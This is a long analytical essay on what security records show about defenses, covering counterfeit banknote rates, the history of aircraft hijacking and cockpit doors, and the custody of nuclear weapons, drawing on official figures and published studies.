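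In 2004 the Bank issued $20, $50 and $100 notes with a holographic stripe, a watermark, a color-shifting thread and a number that appears whole only when the note is held up to the light. It upgraded the $5 and $10 notes over the next two years. It also taught shop staff what to check, urged police and prosecutors to treat counterfeiting as a serious crime, and worked with banks to remove older notes faster. The rate fell to 326 per million in 2005 and 221 in 2006, according to the Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006*. The RCMP reported a rate of 133 for July 2007.

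Nearly three-quarters of the fakes that Canadians found during this decline imitated older notes, which suggests the new features helped. But the Bank also credits police raids, stricter courts and better checking by shops. All of these changed within the same few years, so the totals cannot show how much each contributed.

The Bank later switched to plastic notes. Central Banking's *Counterfeiting rate ‘extremely low’ for Canadian polymer notes* reported a rate of 0.56 fakes per million for these notes when they made up 75% of the notes in circulation. Forgers soon began to catch up. Bank of Canada figures show about 2,100 fake plastic $100 notes in 2016 and 11,600 in 2018, when they were 85% of all fake $100 notes. The Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2025* announces a new $20 note for early 2027. A low rate therefore depends on having the next design ready when forgers master the current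 one, and Canada had no new design ready in 2001.

### What the count measures

All these rates measure how common fakes are. They do not measure a forger's success rate per attempt, which may be high. Somebody had usually accepted a fake before it was counted, so most of the 444,000 euro fakes probably represent at least one success.

Canada publishes something closer to a success rate for forgers, because the RCMP separates fakes that entered circulation from those that police seized first. Of all the fakes it recorded, 84% had entered circulation in 2016 but only 23% in 2025. These figures are still a poor guide to how often cashiers accept fakes, because they include fakes that police seized before anyone tried to spend them and may omit fakes that cashiers handed back. Finding out whether forgers usually fool cashiers requires detection experiments.

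The number of genuine notes is also a doubtful basis for comparison. Currency News' *PPM Gives False Sense of Security About Counterfeiting* cites central bank studies suggesting that only about 20% of notes are used for everyday payments. People keep most of the rest as savings or hold them abroad. Since forgers spend their fakes, the article argues for comparing the fakes with the notes people spend, which would raise the euro rate from 14 to about 70 per million.

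But that correction leaves out how quickly fakes disappear. Judson thinks a fake dollar lasts about a month on average. If fake euros last as long, about a twelfth of a year's fakes are in use at any one time. Together, the two corrections give about six fakes per million notes in everyday use, which is lower than the official rate. This is a rough calculation, because good fakes last longer and a fake that is spent twice has two victims but is counted as one note.

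### Fakes that nobody finds

A count of detected fakes will be too low if many escape detection, so Judson checks for this with two sets of American data. The Federal Reserve's machines found 7.6 suspected fakes per million $100 notes in 2023, down from 56.7 in 1996. If the notes they process are typical, the country had between $2.8 million and $8.5 million in fake $100s, depending on how many genuine notes are abroad. But those notes probably contain fewer fakes than average, because shops and commercial banks have already removed many, and others find about 30 fakes for every one the Federal Reserve finds.

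Multiplying Judson's estimate by 30 would give up to $255 million in fake $100s. She considers this far too high because the fakes that others find are mostly crude and don't last long. She starts instead from the Secret Service's count of $76 million in fake $100s passed during the year. If each lasted a month, about $6 million would be in circulation at a time, which is within the range from the machines. Allowing for fakes that last longer and for other denominations, she concludes that the total for all fakes is probably about $15 million and at most about $30 million.

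The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems because it depends on fakes lasting one month, an estimate based on investigators' experience. If they lasted three months, there would be about $19 million in fake $100s alone. Still, sorting limits how wrong the count can be. A fake that fools hurried shoppers will usually reach a sorting machine, so a large hidden stock would have to be notes that people keep out of the banking system or that machines cannot recognize. Judson assumes that the Federal Reserve catches every fake it receives, an assumption that cannot be tested with her data.

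### The superdollar

The "superdollar", a family of excellent fake $100 and $50 notes, is the closest thing to a test of how well sorting works against a rich attacker. A cash handler at the Philippine central bank noticed the first one in 1989. Merritt told the Senate that its makers used the same printing methods as the US government, on similar paper with colored fibers, a security thread and a watermark. The makers kept producing new versions to correct the flaws that banks and police had used to recognize earlier ones. Superdollars often went unnoticed until they reached the Federal Reserve, although Merritt said people could learn to recognize them with minimal training.

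The Secret Service traced the notes to North Korea. *North Korean Counterfeiting of U.S. Currency* (Nanto, 2009), a report for the US Congress, treats it as confirmed that North Koreans passed superdollars but is more cautious about who printed them. North Korea denied any involvement, much of the American evidence was secret, and some observers doubted that the country could make notes of such quality.

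Superdollars remained rare, whoever made them. The Secret Service had seized about $50 million of them by 2006, compared with over $380 million in fakes from Colombia over the same period. Nanto cites estimates that North Korea earned $15 million to $25 million a year from them. That equals $19 to $32 per million dollars in circulation at the time, and is several times the $2.8 million a year that the Secret Service seized. If both figures are right, most superdollars escaped seizure.

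The security features therefore did not stop this attacker from making fakes that people accepted. Distributing them seems to have been harder. Police in Europe and Asia caught North Korean officials passing the notes in the 1990s, though diplomatic status protected them from prosecution. In 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, of circulating fake dollars for North Korea. Macau's authorities froze $25 million in North Korean accounts, and banks in several other countries stopped dealing with North Korean customers, including some legitimate traders. A forger's profits also depend on people trusting the dollar, so a state that wanted to damage the currency might have acted differently.

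Superdollars later stopped turning up. A researcher whom VICE News interviewed thought that either North Korea had given up or its fakes had become so good that nobody was catching them. A count of detected fakes cannot rule out the second explanation.

### What happens as people use less cash

Counterfeiters have fewer chances to pass fakes when people make fewer cash payments. The Bank of England attributes the fall in counterfeiting since 2019 partly to the move to electronic payments, along with plastic notes, the withdrawal of paper ones and police work. The low in euro counterfeiting during the pandemic fits the same explanation. Mitchell's *Low Levels of Euro Counterfeiting for 2022* attributes that year's increase to the recovery of cash spending, but also links the longer decline to the second series of euro notes.

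Some of the crime may have moved to other forms of payment. Judson puts US credit card fraud at $12 billion in 2021, over 100 times the value of the fake notes that Americans accepted in 2023. Card fraud would have grown with card use even if no forger had switched to it, so the comparison doesn't prove displacement. But with card fraud this large, a very low counterfeiting rate is weak evidence that payments as a whole have become safe.

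Forgers who stay with cash have also changed their methods. In Canada, offset presses, which print from plates, accounted for 65 of the fakes recorded in 2015 and about 111,000 in 2025. Currency News describes criminals who import "movie money", notes printed as film props, and sometimes add fake hologram stickers before selling the notes on social media. These criminals need no press, and would probably face lesser charges if caught than someone who prints fakes. Cashiers may also become easier to fool as cash becomes unfamiliar. A low counterfeiting rate can itself weaken the defense, because people who expect all notes to be genuine have less reason to check them.

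### Why a small leak is tolerable

A successful forgery usually costs one person the value of one note. The fakes that Americans accepted in 2023 cost about 30 cents per resident. To do more damage, a forger has to pass more notes, and each one gives somebody another chance to notice the forgery. The harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of fakes accepted, so stopping most of them prevents most of the loss.

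Some American shops can detect fakes but tell staff to accept them, because an argument with a customer could turn violent. That policy would be absurd if one fake could kill thousands of people. With banknotes, even a large increase in successful counterfeiting costs little. When the number of fakes found in Britain doubled in 2025, their face value rose by less than £2 million.

The loss from counterfeiting can exceed the value of the fake notes if people stop trusting genuine ones. Merritt reported that many banks and merchants in Taiwan in 2004 and Peru in 2005 refused all $100 notes after small caches of superdollars were found. Canada's fake $100 notes had a similar effect. Central banks therefore need to keep fakes rare enough that shops continue to accept cash without much thought, which is easier than stopping every forger. The Bank of Canada's target is fewer than 30 fakes per million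 notes.

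## Before-and-after comparisons: aircraft hijacking

Hijackings are much harder to miss than forged banknotes, so historical counts of them are fairly complete. Governments also introduced their main defenses on known dates, which lets researchers compare the years before and after each one.

### The rise and fall of hijacking

Before 1968, the world never had more than ten hijackings in a year. Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today*, which uses records from the Aviation Safety Network, counts 305 from 1968 to 1972. Many of the hijackers wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba, and few killed anyone; the hijackings caused 46 deaths in total.

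In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring screening of all passengers and their carry-on bags. From then until 2001 there were roughly 20 to 40 hijackings a year worldwide. Since 2001 there have usually been no more than a handful a year, with almost no deaths.

Hijacking attempts fell most steeply in the United States in the 1970s. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, assembled records of 1,101 attempts worldwide from 1931 to 2003. Attempts on flights from American airports peaked at 39 in 1969 and fell to two in 1973. Elsewhere they peaked at 64 in 1970 and fell to 14 in 1975. Attempts later rose again. The United States had 20 in 1980 and 21 in 1983, with screening in place, and other countries had 39 in 1990.

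### What screening did in the 1970s

In 1978, the economist William Landes made an early estimate of the effect of screening. As Dugan and colleagues summarize his work, he studied quarterly figures, mainly for American aircraft, from 1961 to 1976. Hijackings were rarer when hijackers faced a higher chance of arrest, a higher chance of prison after arrest, and longer sentences. Using the figures up to 1972, he estimated that if airports had not begun screening everyone and the chance of arrest had stayed at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976 than the 11 that took place. If he was right, the changes prevented about 80% to 85% of hijackings in those years.

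The projection assumes that the wave would have continued. Hijackers imitated one another, so the wave might have subsided anyway, or a small change might have ended it. In November 1971 a man using the name D.B. Cooper extorted $200,000 from an airline and escaped by parachute, and a series of similar attempts followed. In a 1986 study of American hijackings from 1968 to 1972, Holden estimated that each successful extortion led to two more attempts, typically within a couple of months, while failed attempts led to none. Such imitation accounted for an estimated 85% of all extortion attempts.

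A moderate defense prevents more hijackings when successful ones inspire imitators. Holden estimated that 15 of every 100 extortion attempts arose independently and the other 85 followed earlier successes. If security halves the success rate, each attempt inspires half as many others, and the 15 independent attempts lead to a total of about 26 instead of 100. Successes then fall by 87%, even though security stops only half of the attempts that would have succeeded. This is a rough calculation from five unusual years, but it shows how hijacking could collapse even if no barrier were close to perfect.

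Dugan and colleagues examined three sets of measures separately. In October 1970 Cuba made hijacking a crime. In January 1972 the FAA ordered tighter screening but let airlines choose among several methods. In January and February 1973 American airports installed metal detectors, the FAA required police at every passenger checkpoint, and the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers. The researchers measured the days between successive attempts, for 826 attempts up to 1985, and estimated how each set of measures changed the rate of new attempts, allowing for the year, the hijackers' motives and recent successes. The table converts their estimates into percentages and leaves out those that could easily be due to chance.

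| Attempts | Cuban law, 1970 | Tighter screening, 1972 | Metal detectors, police and Cuban agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | no clear change | no clear change | 61% lower |
| From US airports | 39% lower | no clear fall | 80% lower |
| From other countries | no clear change | 40% lower | 48% lower |
| Diverted to Cuba | 34% lower | no clear change | 62% lower |
| By terrorists | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
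| By others | no clear change | no clear change | 63% lower |

The evidence is strongest for the 1973 measures. They also seem to have made the remaining attempts less likely to succeed. The estimated success rate for flights from American airports fell from 30% to 5%. But all three measures began within about a month, so the figures cannot show how much the metal detectors contributed. Cuba's change of policy probably mattered too, since a hijacker gains little from reaching a country that will imprison him.

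The 1972 order applied only to flights from American airports, yet in the table, hijacking attempts declined only on flights from other countries. The order is unlikely to have caused that decline. Something else was probably changing at the same time, and it could have affected the other before-and-after estimates as well.

### Terrorists and displacement

Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures discouraged ordinary hijackers but not terrorists. This fits the idea that someone willing to die cares little about prison. But the statistical evidence for their conclusion is weak. Their best estimate is a 47% fall in attempts by terrorists after the 1973 measures. With only 123 such attempts in the analysis, the data are compatible with anything from a 76% fall to a 17% rise. The difference between the measures' effects on terrorists and on other hijackers could also be due to chance.

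Another study did find an effect on terrorists. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler analyzed quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They modeled several types of attack together to see whether one type rose when another fell. Hijackings dropped after airports installed metal detectors, but terrorists took more hostages in other ways, such as kidnapping. After the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on the buildings fell and assassinations of people outside them rose.

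A count of hijackings alone would not show this displacement. The metal detectors may still have reduced the harm, since a kidnapper usually holds fewer people than a hijacker.

### A decade without hijackings

The United States had no hijackings from 1991 to 2000, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Figure 3 Worldwide Civil Aviation Hijackings* (2011). Dugan and colleagues list one failed attempt, in July 2000, by a man who boarded an aircraft in New York and was in custody before takeoff. By either count, airport security appeared to have solved the problem until September 11, 2001, when four groups hijacked four airliners in attacks that killed nearly 3,000 people.

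Ten years without a hijacking was weaker evidence than it seemed. By the rule of three, it put an upper limit on the underlying rate of about one hijacking every three years. Even that limit assumed that hijackings would be independent and future hijackers would resemble past ones. The September 11 attacks violated both assumptions, because a single organization planned all four hijackings and the hijackers had a new purpose.

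Before 2001, airline security was designed to deal with hijackers who wanted to land. Metal detectors made it hard to carry a gun aboard, but airlines allowed knives with short blades. Crews followed the industry's "common strategy" of cooperating with hijackers and avoiding confrontation. This was reasonable when most hijackers let their hostages go, and it helped people survive, but it also meant that a few men with knives could take over an airliner.

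The standard measure of success reflected the same assumption. In the FAA's data, a hijacking counts as successful if the hijackers take control, reach their destination and are not immediately arrested or killed on landing. Dugan and colleagues point out that by this definition the September 11 hijackings failed. An analyst who carefully tracked the official success rate could still have missed the kind of attack that mattered most.

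### How much the doors did

After the September 11 attacks, the FAA required airlines serving the United States to have reinforced cockpit doors by 2003. The doors resist small-arms fire and attempts to break in. No hijacker from the passenger cabin has since flown an airliner into a target, but a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the doors' effect.

American flights had no hijackings, or perhaps one failed attempt, in the ten years before 2001, so a low count afterwards doesn't show that the doors helped. The worldwide fall is more informative, but hijackings were already fairly rare, with only 11 in 2001. Our World in Data describes a sudden drop after September 2001, when screening also became stricter in many countries. The American deadline for the new doors came more than a year later.

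Passengers changed their behavior even sooner. On the fourth aircraft, passengers learned by telephone what had happened to the other three and fought the hijackers, and the plane crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Passengers and crew also overpowered the shoe bomber of 2001 and the underwear bomber of 2009. *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) quotes Thomas Kean, who chaired the official inquiry into September 11, as calling the flying public the best defense.

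The doors also depend on a change in crew behavior. The Congressional Research Service's *Secondary Cockpit Barriers for Airline Aircraft* (2023) notes that the common strategy would have made physical barriers largely irrelevant, because a crew that cooperates with a hijacker will open the door for him. Refusing to cooperate also depends to some extent on the door, since pilots behind a flimsy one may soon have to fight. A strong door gives passengers time to understand what is happening and act, and the passengers keep the attacker from working on the door undisturbed. Multiplying separate success rates for doors, crews and passengers therefore misses part of the benefit of having all three.

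A locked cockpit door does not prevent every kind of hijacking. In March 2016, a man wearing a fake explosive belt forced an EgyptAir flight to divert to Cyprus by threatening from the cabin to blow up the plane. But the door makes it much harder to use the aircraft as a weapon, which is what made September 11 so much worse than earlier hijackings.

Some passengers still try to get into the cockpit. In June 2021, a passenger on a Delta flight from Los Angeles to Nashville beat on the cockpit door until others restrained him. In February 2022, a flight attendant on an American Airlines flight hit a man with a coffee pot during a struggle near the cockpit. These cases show that the door and the people around it can stop one agitated passenger. They are weak evidence of how well those defenses would work against a trained team, and there are too few well-documented attempts by such teams to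 estimate a success rate.

### What the extra layers are worth

The historical record doesn't show how much each layer contributes, so Stewart and Mueller modeled it. They considered a team that tries to hijack an airliner and crash it into a chosen target, and multiplied the failure rates of the layers, as they later did for bombs. They gave each of 11 measures before boarding a 10% chance of stopping the team. After boarding, they gave passengers a 5% chance of stopping it, the crew 10%, any police officers on the flight 1%, and the locked door 75%. In the model, these layers together stop 93% of attempts.

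With these figures, 66 of every 1,000 attempts would succeed, compared with 266 without the door. The door is by far the strongest layer in the model, but only because Stewart and Mueller assumed it would be. They had no data to estimate its effectiveness and chose 75% as a cautious figure because crews sometimes open the door in flight. If the true figure is half that, 166 of every 1,000 attempts would succeed.

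Stewart and Mueller then calculated how often terrorists would have to attempt such an attack for three further measures to be worth their cost. The measures are secondary barriers, which are light gates that block the way to the cockpit while its door is open; the armed-pilots program, in which volunteers carry guns to defend the cockpit; and air marshals, who are armed officers travelling among the passengers. Stewart and Mueller assumed that a successful attack would cost $50 billion, roughly midway between a repeat of the Pentagon attack (about $10 billion) and an attack on the scale of the World Trade Center (about $100 billion).

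| Measure | Cost per year | Increase in the share of attempts stopped | Attempts needed to justify the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5 percentage points | one every 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2 points | one every 45 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1 point | 2.4 every year |

Marshals do badly because they are expensive and rarely present. By outside estimates, they are on less than 5% of American flights. Stewart and Mueller doubled that to 10%, to allow for marshals choosing riskier flights, and assumed that a marshal on board would nearly always stop an attack. Even with these assumptions, their unrounded estimate of the benefit is only 0.6 points, and using that figure would raise the break-even rate to four attempts a year. Between 2001 and the time of the study, marshals made several dozen arrests, none related to terrorism.

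The doors themselves look very cost-effective by the same method. Stewart and Mueller estimate that they cost $300 million to $500 million over ten years. In their model, the doors add 20 percentage points to the share of attempts stopped, so even at $500 million they would pay for themselves if terrorists made one attempt every 200 years.

The ranking is more reliable than the numbers. Even if a successful attack cost only $10 billion and secondary barriers added three percentage points instead of five, one attempt every 22 years would be enough to justify the cost of the barriers. Justifying the cost of marshals would take more than one attempt every two years, even if an attack cost $100 billion and marshals added two points. Stewart and Mueller suggest fitting barriers to every airliner, doubling the budget for armed pilots and cutting the budget for marshals by three-quarters. They estimate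 that keeping all the marshals as well would stop only another 0.1% of attempts, at a cost of $900 million a year.

The record since 2001 supports part of this. If nobody has seriously attempted such an attack in the United States for 25 years, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about one attempt every eight years, far below the rate that would justify marshals. But a defender cannot tell from the record whether to expect an attempt every ten years or every 500, so it does not settle whether barriers or armed pilots are worthwhile. The record could also understate the value of marshals, because they may deter terrorists from making an attempt.

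### Secondary barriers

Pilots sometimes have to open the cockpit door in flight to use the toilet, collect a meal or change shifts. For those few seconds, the strongest layer of defense is missing. Exploiting these openings is an old idea. The official inquiry could not establish how the September 11 hijackers got into the cockpits, but the Congressional Research Service reports that the inquiry found evidence that they had asked when the doors would be open.

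Many crews block the aisle with a food trolley when the cockpit door opens. A secondary barrier, which is a lockable folding gate made of metal rods or cables, works better. It only has to hold long enough for the pilots to close the door.

The pilots' union asked the government in 2007 to make the gates compulsory by 2010. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to require them on new airliners within a year, but the FAA did not issue a final rule until June 2023. The rule was due to cover aircraft delivered from the summer of 2025, but the FAA then gave airlines about another year. The rule does not cover cargo aircraft, foreign airlines or airliners already in service. Because airlines replace their fleets slowly, the FAA did not expect most American airliners to have gates until 2047.

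In August 2026 the union urged the FAA to require barriers on existing aircraft too (Kirby 2026, *ALPA urges FAA to require secondary cockpit barrier retrofits*). The Congressional Research Service estimated that equipping the whole passenger fleet of about 5,900 aircraft would cost $71 million to $207 million, and somewhat more if older aircraft were harder to fit. The FAA calculated that barriers on new aircraft would be worth their cost if terrorists made at least one attempt every 150 years. This is close to Stewart and Mueller's figure, although the FAA assumed that a barrier always works.

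Regulators have known for more than twenty years about a gap in one of the world's most admired defenses, and have left it mostly open. No one has used it, which suggests that few capable people have been trying. If many had been, an attack through the gap would probably have killed people by now.

### When the attacker is behind the door

A cockpit door that keeps hijackers out also blocks rescuers. Stewart and Mueller warned that the door could protect attackers who got into the cockpit while it was open. A pilot who wants to crash the aircraft has the same protection and doesn't have to break in.

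On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. His co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend. The captain asked to be let in and then tried to break the door down. The door held, and the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The door had an emergency keypad, but its designers had let a pilot inside override it so that a hijacker could not get in by forcing a flight attendant to reveal the code. In November 2013, the captain of a Mozambican airliner had also locked out his co-pilot and crashed the plane, killing 33 people.

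The doors probably did not cause all of these deaths, since a pilot can crash an airliner even when a colleague reaches him. In 1999, before airlines had reinforced doors, the captain of EgyptAir flight 990 got back to the cockpit while his relief co-pilot was putting the aircraft into a dive, but he could not save it, and 217 people died. (American investigators attributed the crash to the co-pilot's actions. Egypt disputed this.) But Lubitz's descent took about ten minutes, so with a weaker door the captain would have had a good chance of reaching the controls.

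After the Germanwings crash, European regulators recommended that two authorized people be in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant would enter whenever a pilot left. This makes it harder for one pilot to lock out the other, but it does not stop a pilot who is prepared to attack a colleague, as happened on flydubai flight FZ1073.

The flight left Dubai for Tel Aviv on September 30, 2026, with 182 people aboard, according to the Associated Press's *FlyDubai co-pilot used cockpit’s crash axe to try seizing control of flight* (2026). Investigators in the United Arab Emirates say the co-pilot attacked the captain, Smit Machchhar, with the cockpit's emergency axe and tried to take control. The aircraft lost around 17,000 feet in about a minute, according to flight-tracking data cited in Al-Monitor's *UAE investigators say flydubai co-pilot was planning 'terrorist act'* (2026). Machchhar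 managed to open the cockpit door, and passengers and crew overpowered the co-pilot. Machchhar later called opening the door a "last push" to get help, according to Al-Monitor's *Indian flydubai pilot opened cockpit door to save passengers* (2026).

Prosecutors gave a slightly different account on October 9 (Pavithran 2026, *flydubai incident*). They said a pilot traveling to fly the return leg became suspicious when he saw the cockpit door open and close repeatedly. He used the access code and found the co-pilot attacking the captain. He, a cabin crew member and several passengers restrained the co-pilot. The return crew then took over and landed in Saudi Arabia. The two accounts may be consistent if the door was moving because the captain was trying to open it.

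In either version, the door hindered the rescue, and the aircraft survived partly by luck. The captain could still resist, and two other pilots were aboard to replace him. If the co-pilot had disabled the captain at once and then blocked the access code, the passengers would have been locked out of the cockpit, as the Germanwings captain was.

The alleged plan was close to a repeat of September 11. *flydubai incident probe* (Pavithran, 2026) reports that prosecutors say the co-pilot meant to crash the plane into the passenger terminal at Tel Aviv's airport. They say he confessed, named the 2001 attacks as his inspiration, and had flown to Tel Aviv twice before to learn the route. They were still checking for accomplices, and no court has tested the allegations.

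Once cockpit doors are hard to force, one would expect attacks to come from people who are allowed inside, and this looks like such a case. But it isn't clear that he chose this method because of the doors. Prosecutors trace his exposure to extremist material to 2017, and he began working for Oman Air in 2020. He may have become a pilot in order to attack, or decided to attack only afterward.

The main defense against an attacker who already has a seat in the cockpit is the process that decides who may fly. Prosecutors say that the co-pilot met flydubai's hiring requirements, including a pilot's license and a certificate of good conduct. But unnamed officials and others told the Associated Press that Oman had earlier stopped him from flying because of concerns about extremist views, and that Oman Air had moved him to an office job. The checks before flydubai hired him seem to have looked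 for criminal convictions, and he apparently had none.

Verification is weaker for pilots than at the cockpit door, because an employer has to judge what a qualified person might intend to do years later, while a lock only has to check a code. According to KSL's *Alleged Flydubai hijacking attempt exposes worrying gaps in aviation security*, there is no international standard for background checks on pilots. A license also carries no record of trouble at previous employers. Alastair Rosenschein, a former airline pilot quoted in the article, wants airlines and countries to share such information and wants pilots to have regular psychological examinations. He would also remove the axe from the cockpit, although crews carry it to reach a fire behind a panel or break out of a damaged aircraft.

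After the flydubai attack, airline executives acknowledged that guarding against a rogue pilot was hard (Payne and Plucinska, 2026, *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack*). Better checks could catch some, especially those who have already worried an employer. But airlines have to trust many thousands of pilots with the controls, and even very good checks will occasionally miss a rogue one.

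## A record without thefts: custody of nuclear weapons

No theft of an intact nuclear weapon has been publicly confirmed in the 81 years since the United States built the first ones. Nine states now own an estimated 12,187 warheads, according to Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026), which reports figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. That is a small number of things to guard compared with euro banknotes, of which there are about 2.6 million for every warhead.

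The record leaves out any theft that a government has kept secret, as well as thefts of uranium and plutonium, which people have stolen. It also leaves out accidents. In the 1960s, American B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed in North Carolina, Spain and Greenland, though no attacker gained a weapon. Some of the weapons went missing, and others broke apart and scattered plutonium, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents. In the North Carolina crash, a bomb went through most of its arming steps as it fell, and a single switch in the "safe" position prevented an explosion.

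The best-known claim of missing weapons came in 1997, when Alexander Lebed, a former secretary of Russia's Security Council, said that Russia could not account for many of its small, portable Soviet-era nuclear bombs. Russian officials denied it. Nobody has publicly shown that such a bomb left state control, but outsiders cannot rule out that one did, because the inventories are secret.

### How custody works

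The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official American handbook, defines custody as responsibility for controlling a weapon's movement and access to it. A warhead is a single object with a serial number, so custodians can count their weapons and tell whether one is missing. They also choose where to keep each weapon and who may go near it. A central bank has neither advantage with its banknotes, because the public has to carry them around.

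Fences, sensors and nearby armed guards protect stored weapons. The barriers only have to delay attackers until the guards arrive, so early detection matters a great deal. Suppose attackers need 15 minutes to get from the first fence to a weapon, and guards need 10 minutes to respond. The guards arrive with five minutes to spare if the alarm sounds at the first fence, but a minute too late if it sounds six minutes after that. If American guards fail to keep attackers out, they have orders to do whatever is necessary to regain the weapon immediately.

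Fences do little against insiders, so the United States investigates the background and health of everyone who works with nuclear weapons, then reviews them periodically. Its two-person rule also requires at least two approved people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, each able to recognize when the other does something wrong. If one custodian in 1,000 were willing to steal a weapon and officers paired custodians at random, only one pair in a million would consist of two people willing to steal. The real figure is probably higher, because friends can recruit each other and a corrupt commander can choose the pair.

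Many weapons also have a permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching the weapon without the code. Some have a device that lets custodians disable the weapon, or one that destroys essential parts if it detects tampering. These devices make theft less rewarding and give the owner time to recover the weapon. Theft would still be dangerous, because a stolen warhead contains the material for a bomb.

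The locks have not always been good, either. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) reports that about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had old four-digit combination locks in the early 1980s. Until 1998, Britain had nuclear bombs that its forces armed by turning a bicycle-lock key. One reason is that armed forces also want to be able to use their weapons. To survive a surprise attack, they spread the weapons out, move them around and give officers the codes in advance, which is the opposite of what they would do to prevent theft.

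### Strength or a lack of attempts

The absence of thefts would be strong evidence of good custody if many capable people had tried to steal a weapon. The nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn gives reasons in *Beyond Crises* (2013) to doubt that many tried, at least in the early decades.

In 1960 members of a congressional committee visited European bases where the United States kept nuclear weapons. At one, they saw aircraft carrying fully operational American bombs, ready to take off with foreign pilots. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The visit led the government to develop the first permissive action links.

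Larger reforms followed the attack on the 1972 Munich Olympics, which showed that a well-armed team could strike in the middle of a rich country. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear program, imposed new security requirements and put Sandia, a weapons laboratory, in charge of developing physical protection. Sandia's engineers studied each path an attacker might take to a weapon and found many serious weaknesses. J. D. Williams, a veteran of the field, told Bunn in 2002 that the United States had avoided losing a weapon before 1973 only because "no one ever tried to take one".

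If Williams was right, the first 28 years of the record, over a third of the total, are no evidence of how well the defense worked. The reforms did not fix everything at once. Sokolski and Tertrais write that a small group of terrorists could easily have stolen American weapons from sites in Germany in the mid-1970s. Around that time, Senator Sam Nunn visited a NATO nuclear base where demoralized guards described regular drinking and drug use. No thefts were recorded then either, so the absence of thefts does not show that the weapons were well guarded.

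Few attempts have come to light since then. The commander of the force guarding Russia's nuclear weapons storage sites confirmed that terrorist teams scouted the sites in 2001. The teams apparently scouted weapons trains too. It isn't clear whether the guards deterred them or they stopped for some other reason.

A more recent plot involved an attacker who became an insider on purpose. Roecker (2025), in *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment*, describes Ethan Melzer, an American soldier who had joined the army to advance an extremist group's aims. In 2020 he planned an attack on his own unit before it moved to a base in Turkey, and he sent members of the group details of how many people guarded the base and how they were armed. Journalists later identified the base as Incirlik, which houses American nuclear weapons. Melzer wanted to cause mass casualties, and Roecker does not report that he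 meant to steal one of the weapons.

Under the rule of three, the upper bound on an attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of serious attempts, which is unknown. The table gives the 95% upper bound for several possible numbers of attempts, assuming that all failed.

| Serious attempts to steal a weapon | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
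| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

Nobody outside the governments concerned knows which row applies, but the public evidence suggests one near the top. Multiplying warheads by years would be misleading because almost none of those warhead-years included an attack, as with the airlines' billions of checked bags. It would make the record look much better, since thirty years at today's total comes to over 365,000 warhead-years without a theft.

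With no thefts in 81 years, the upper bound on the theft rate is about one every 27 years, or one every 18 years if we count only the years since 1973. Even the lower of these rates would be alarming.

Deterrence may explain part of the record since 1973, but it does not explain the earlier years very well, because the defenses were poor then and there were still no known thefts. Perhaps would-be thieves did not know how poor the defenses were, or perhaps very few people wanted a nuclear weapon enough to risk their lives for one.

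### Custody during political crises

Guards, locks and the two-person rule all depend on people continuing to obey the same government. A coup or revolution can undermine all of them at once, a common-cause failure that better fences would not prevent.

One of the four examples Sokolski and Tertrais collected is from April 1961, when French officers attempted a coup in Algeria while a nuclear device was at a test site there. It was unclear which generals the men in charge of the device would obey. Bunn mentions that its core was driven across the desert in a Citroën 2CV, a small, basic car. The French detonated the device during the coup.

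In 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, China's missile force launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated areas to show its revolutionary spirit. Some people regard the test as unauthorized. Around the end of that year, the Communist Party leader in Xinjiang apparently made an indirect threat to seize the country's nuclear test site.

As the Soviet Union was collapsing, a crowd tried to stop a plane from taking nuclear weapons to a safer place. Soldiers fired cannon into the runway to scare the crowd away so the plane could leave before armed gangs arrived. In the chapter on Pakistan, the fourth example, Feroz Hassan Khan argues that the country's political turmoil has never seriously threatened control of its nuclear weapons. Bunn is less reassured, because attackers have struck heavily guarded Pakistani military sites, including the army's headquarters, apparently with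 inside help.

The governments kept their weapons in all four cases. Bunn points out that in most of them nobody knows in detail how close the government came to losing control, who might have been trying to take the weapons, or what those people planned. Sokolski adds that participants may have reasons to embellish or lie. So historians cannot say whether these crises should count as failed attempts.

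### The flight from Minot

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The crew thought the missiles were unarmed. According to Kristensen's *Nuclear Safety and the Saga About the Missing Bent Spear*, nearly 36 hours passed before the Air Force realized the warheads were missing, and the missiles sat unguarded at Barksdale for hours.

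Staff at Minot once marked nuclear missiles with orange cones and several placards, but by 2007 they used only a sheet of paper, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. Four groups were supposed to check the missiles before takeoff, and none caught the mistake. People at the base had become used to skipping steps, which weakened all four checks at once.

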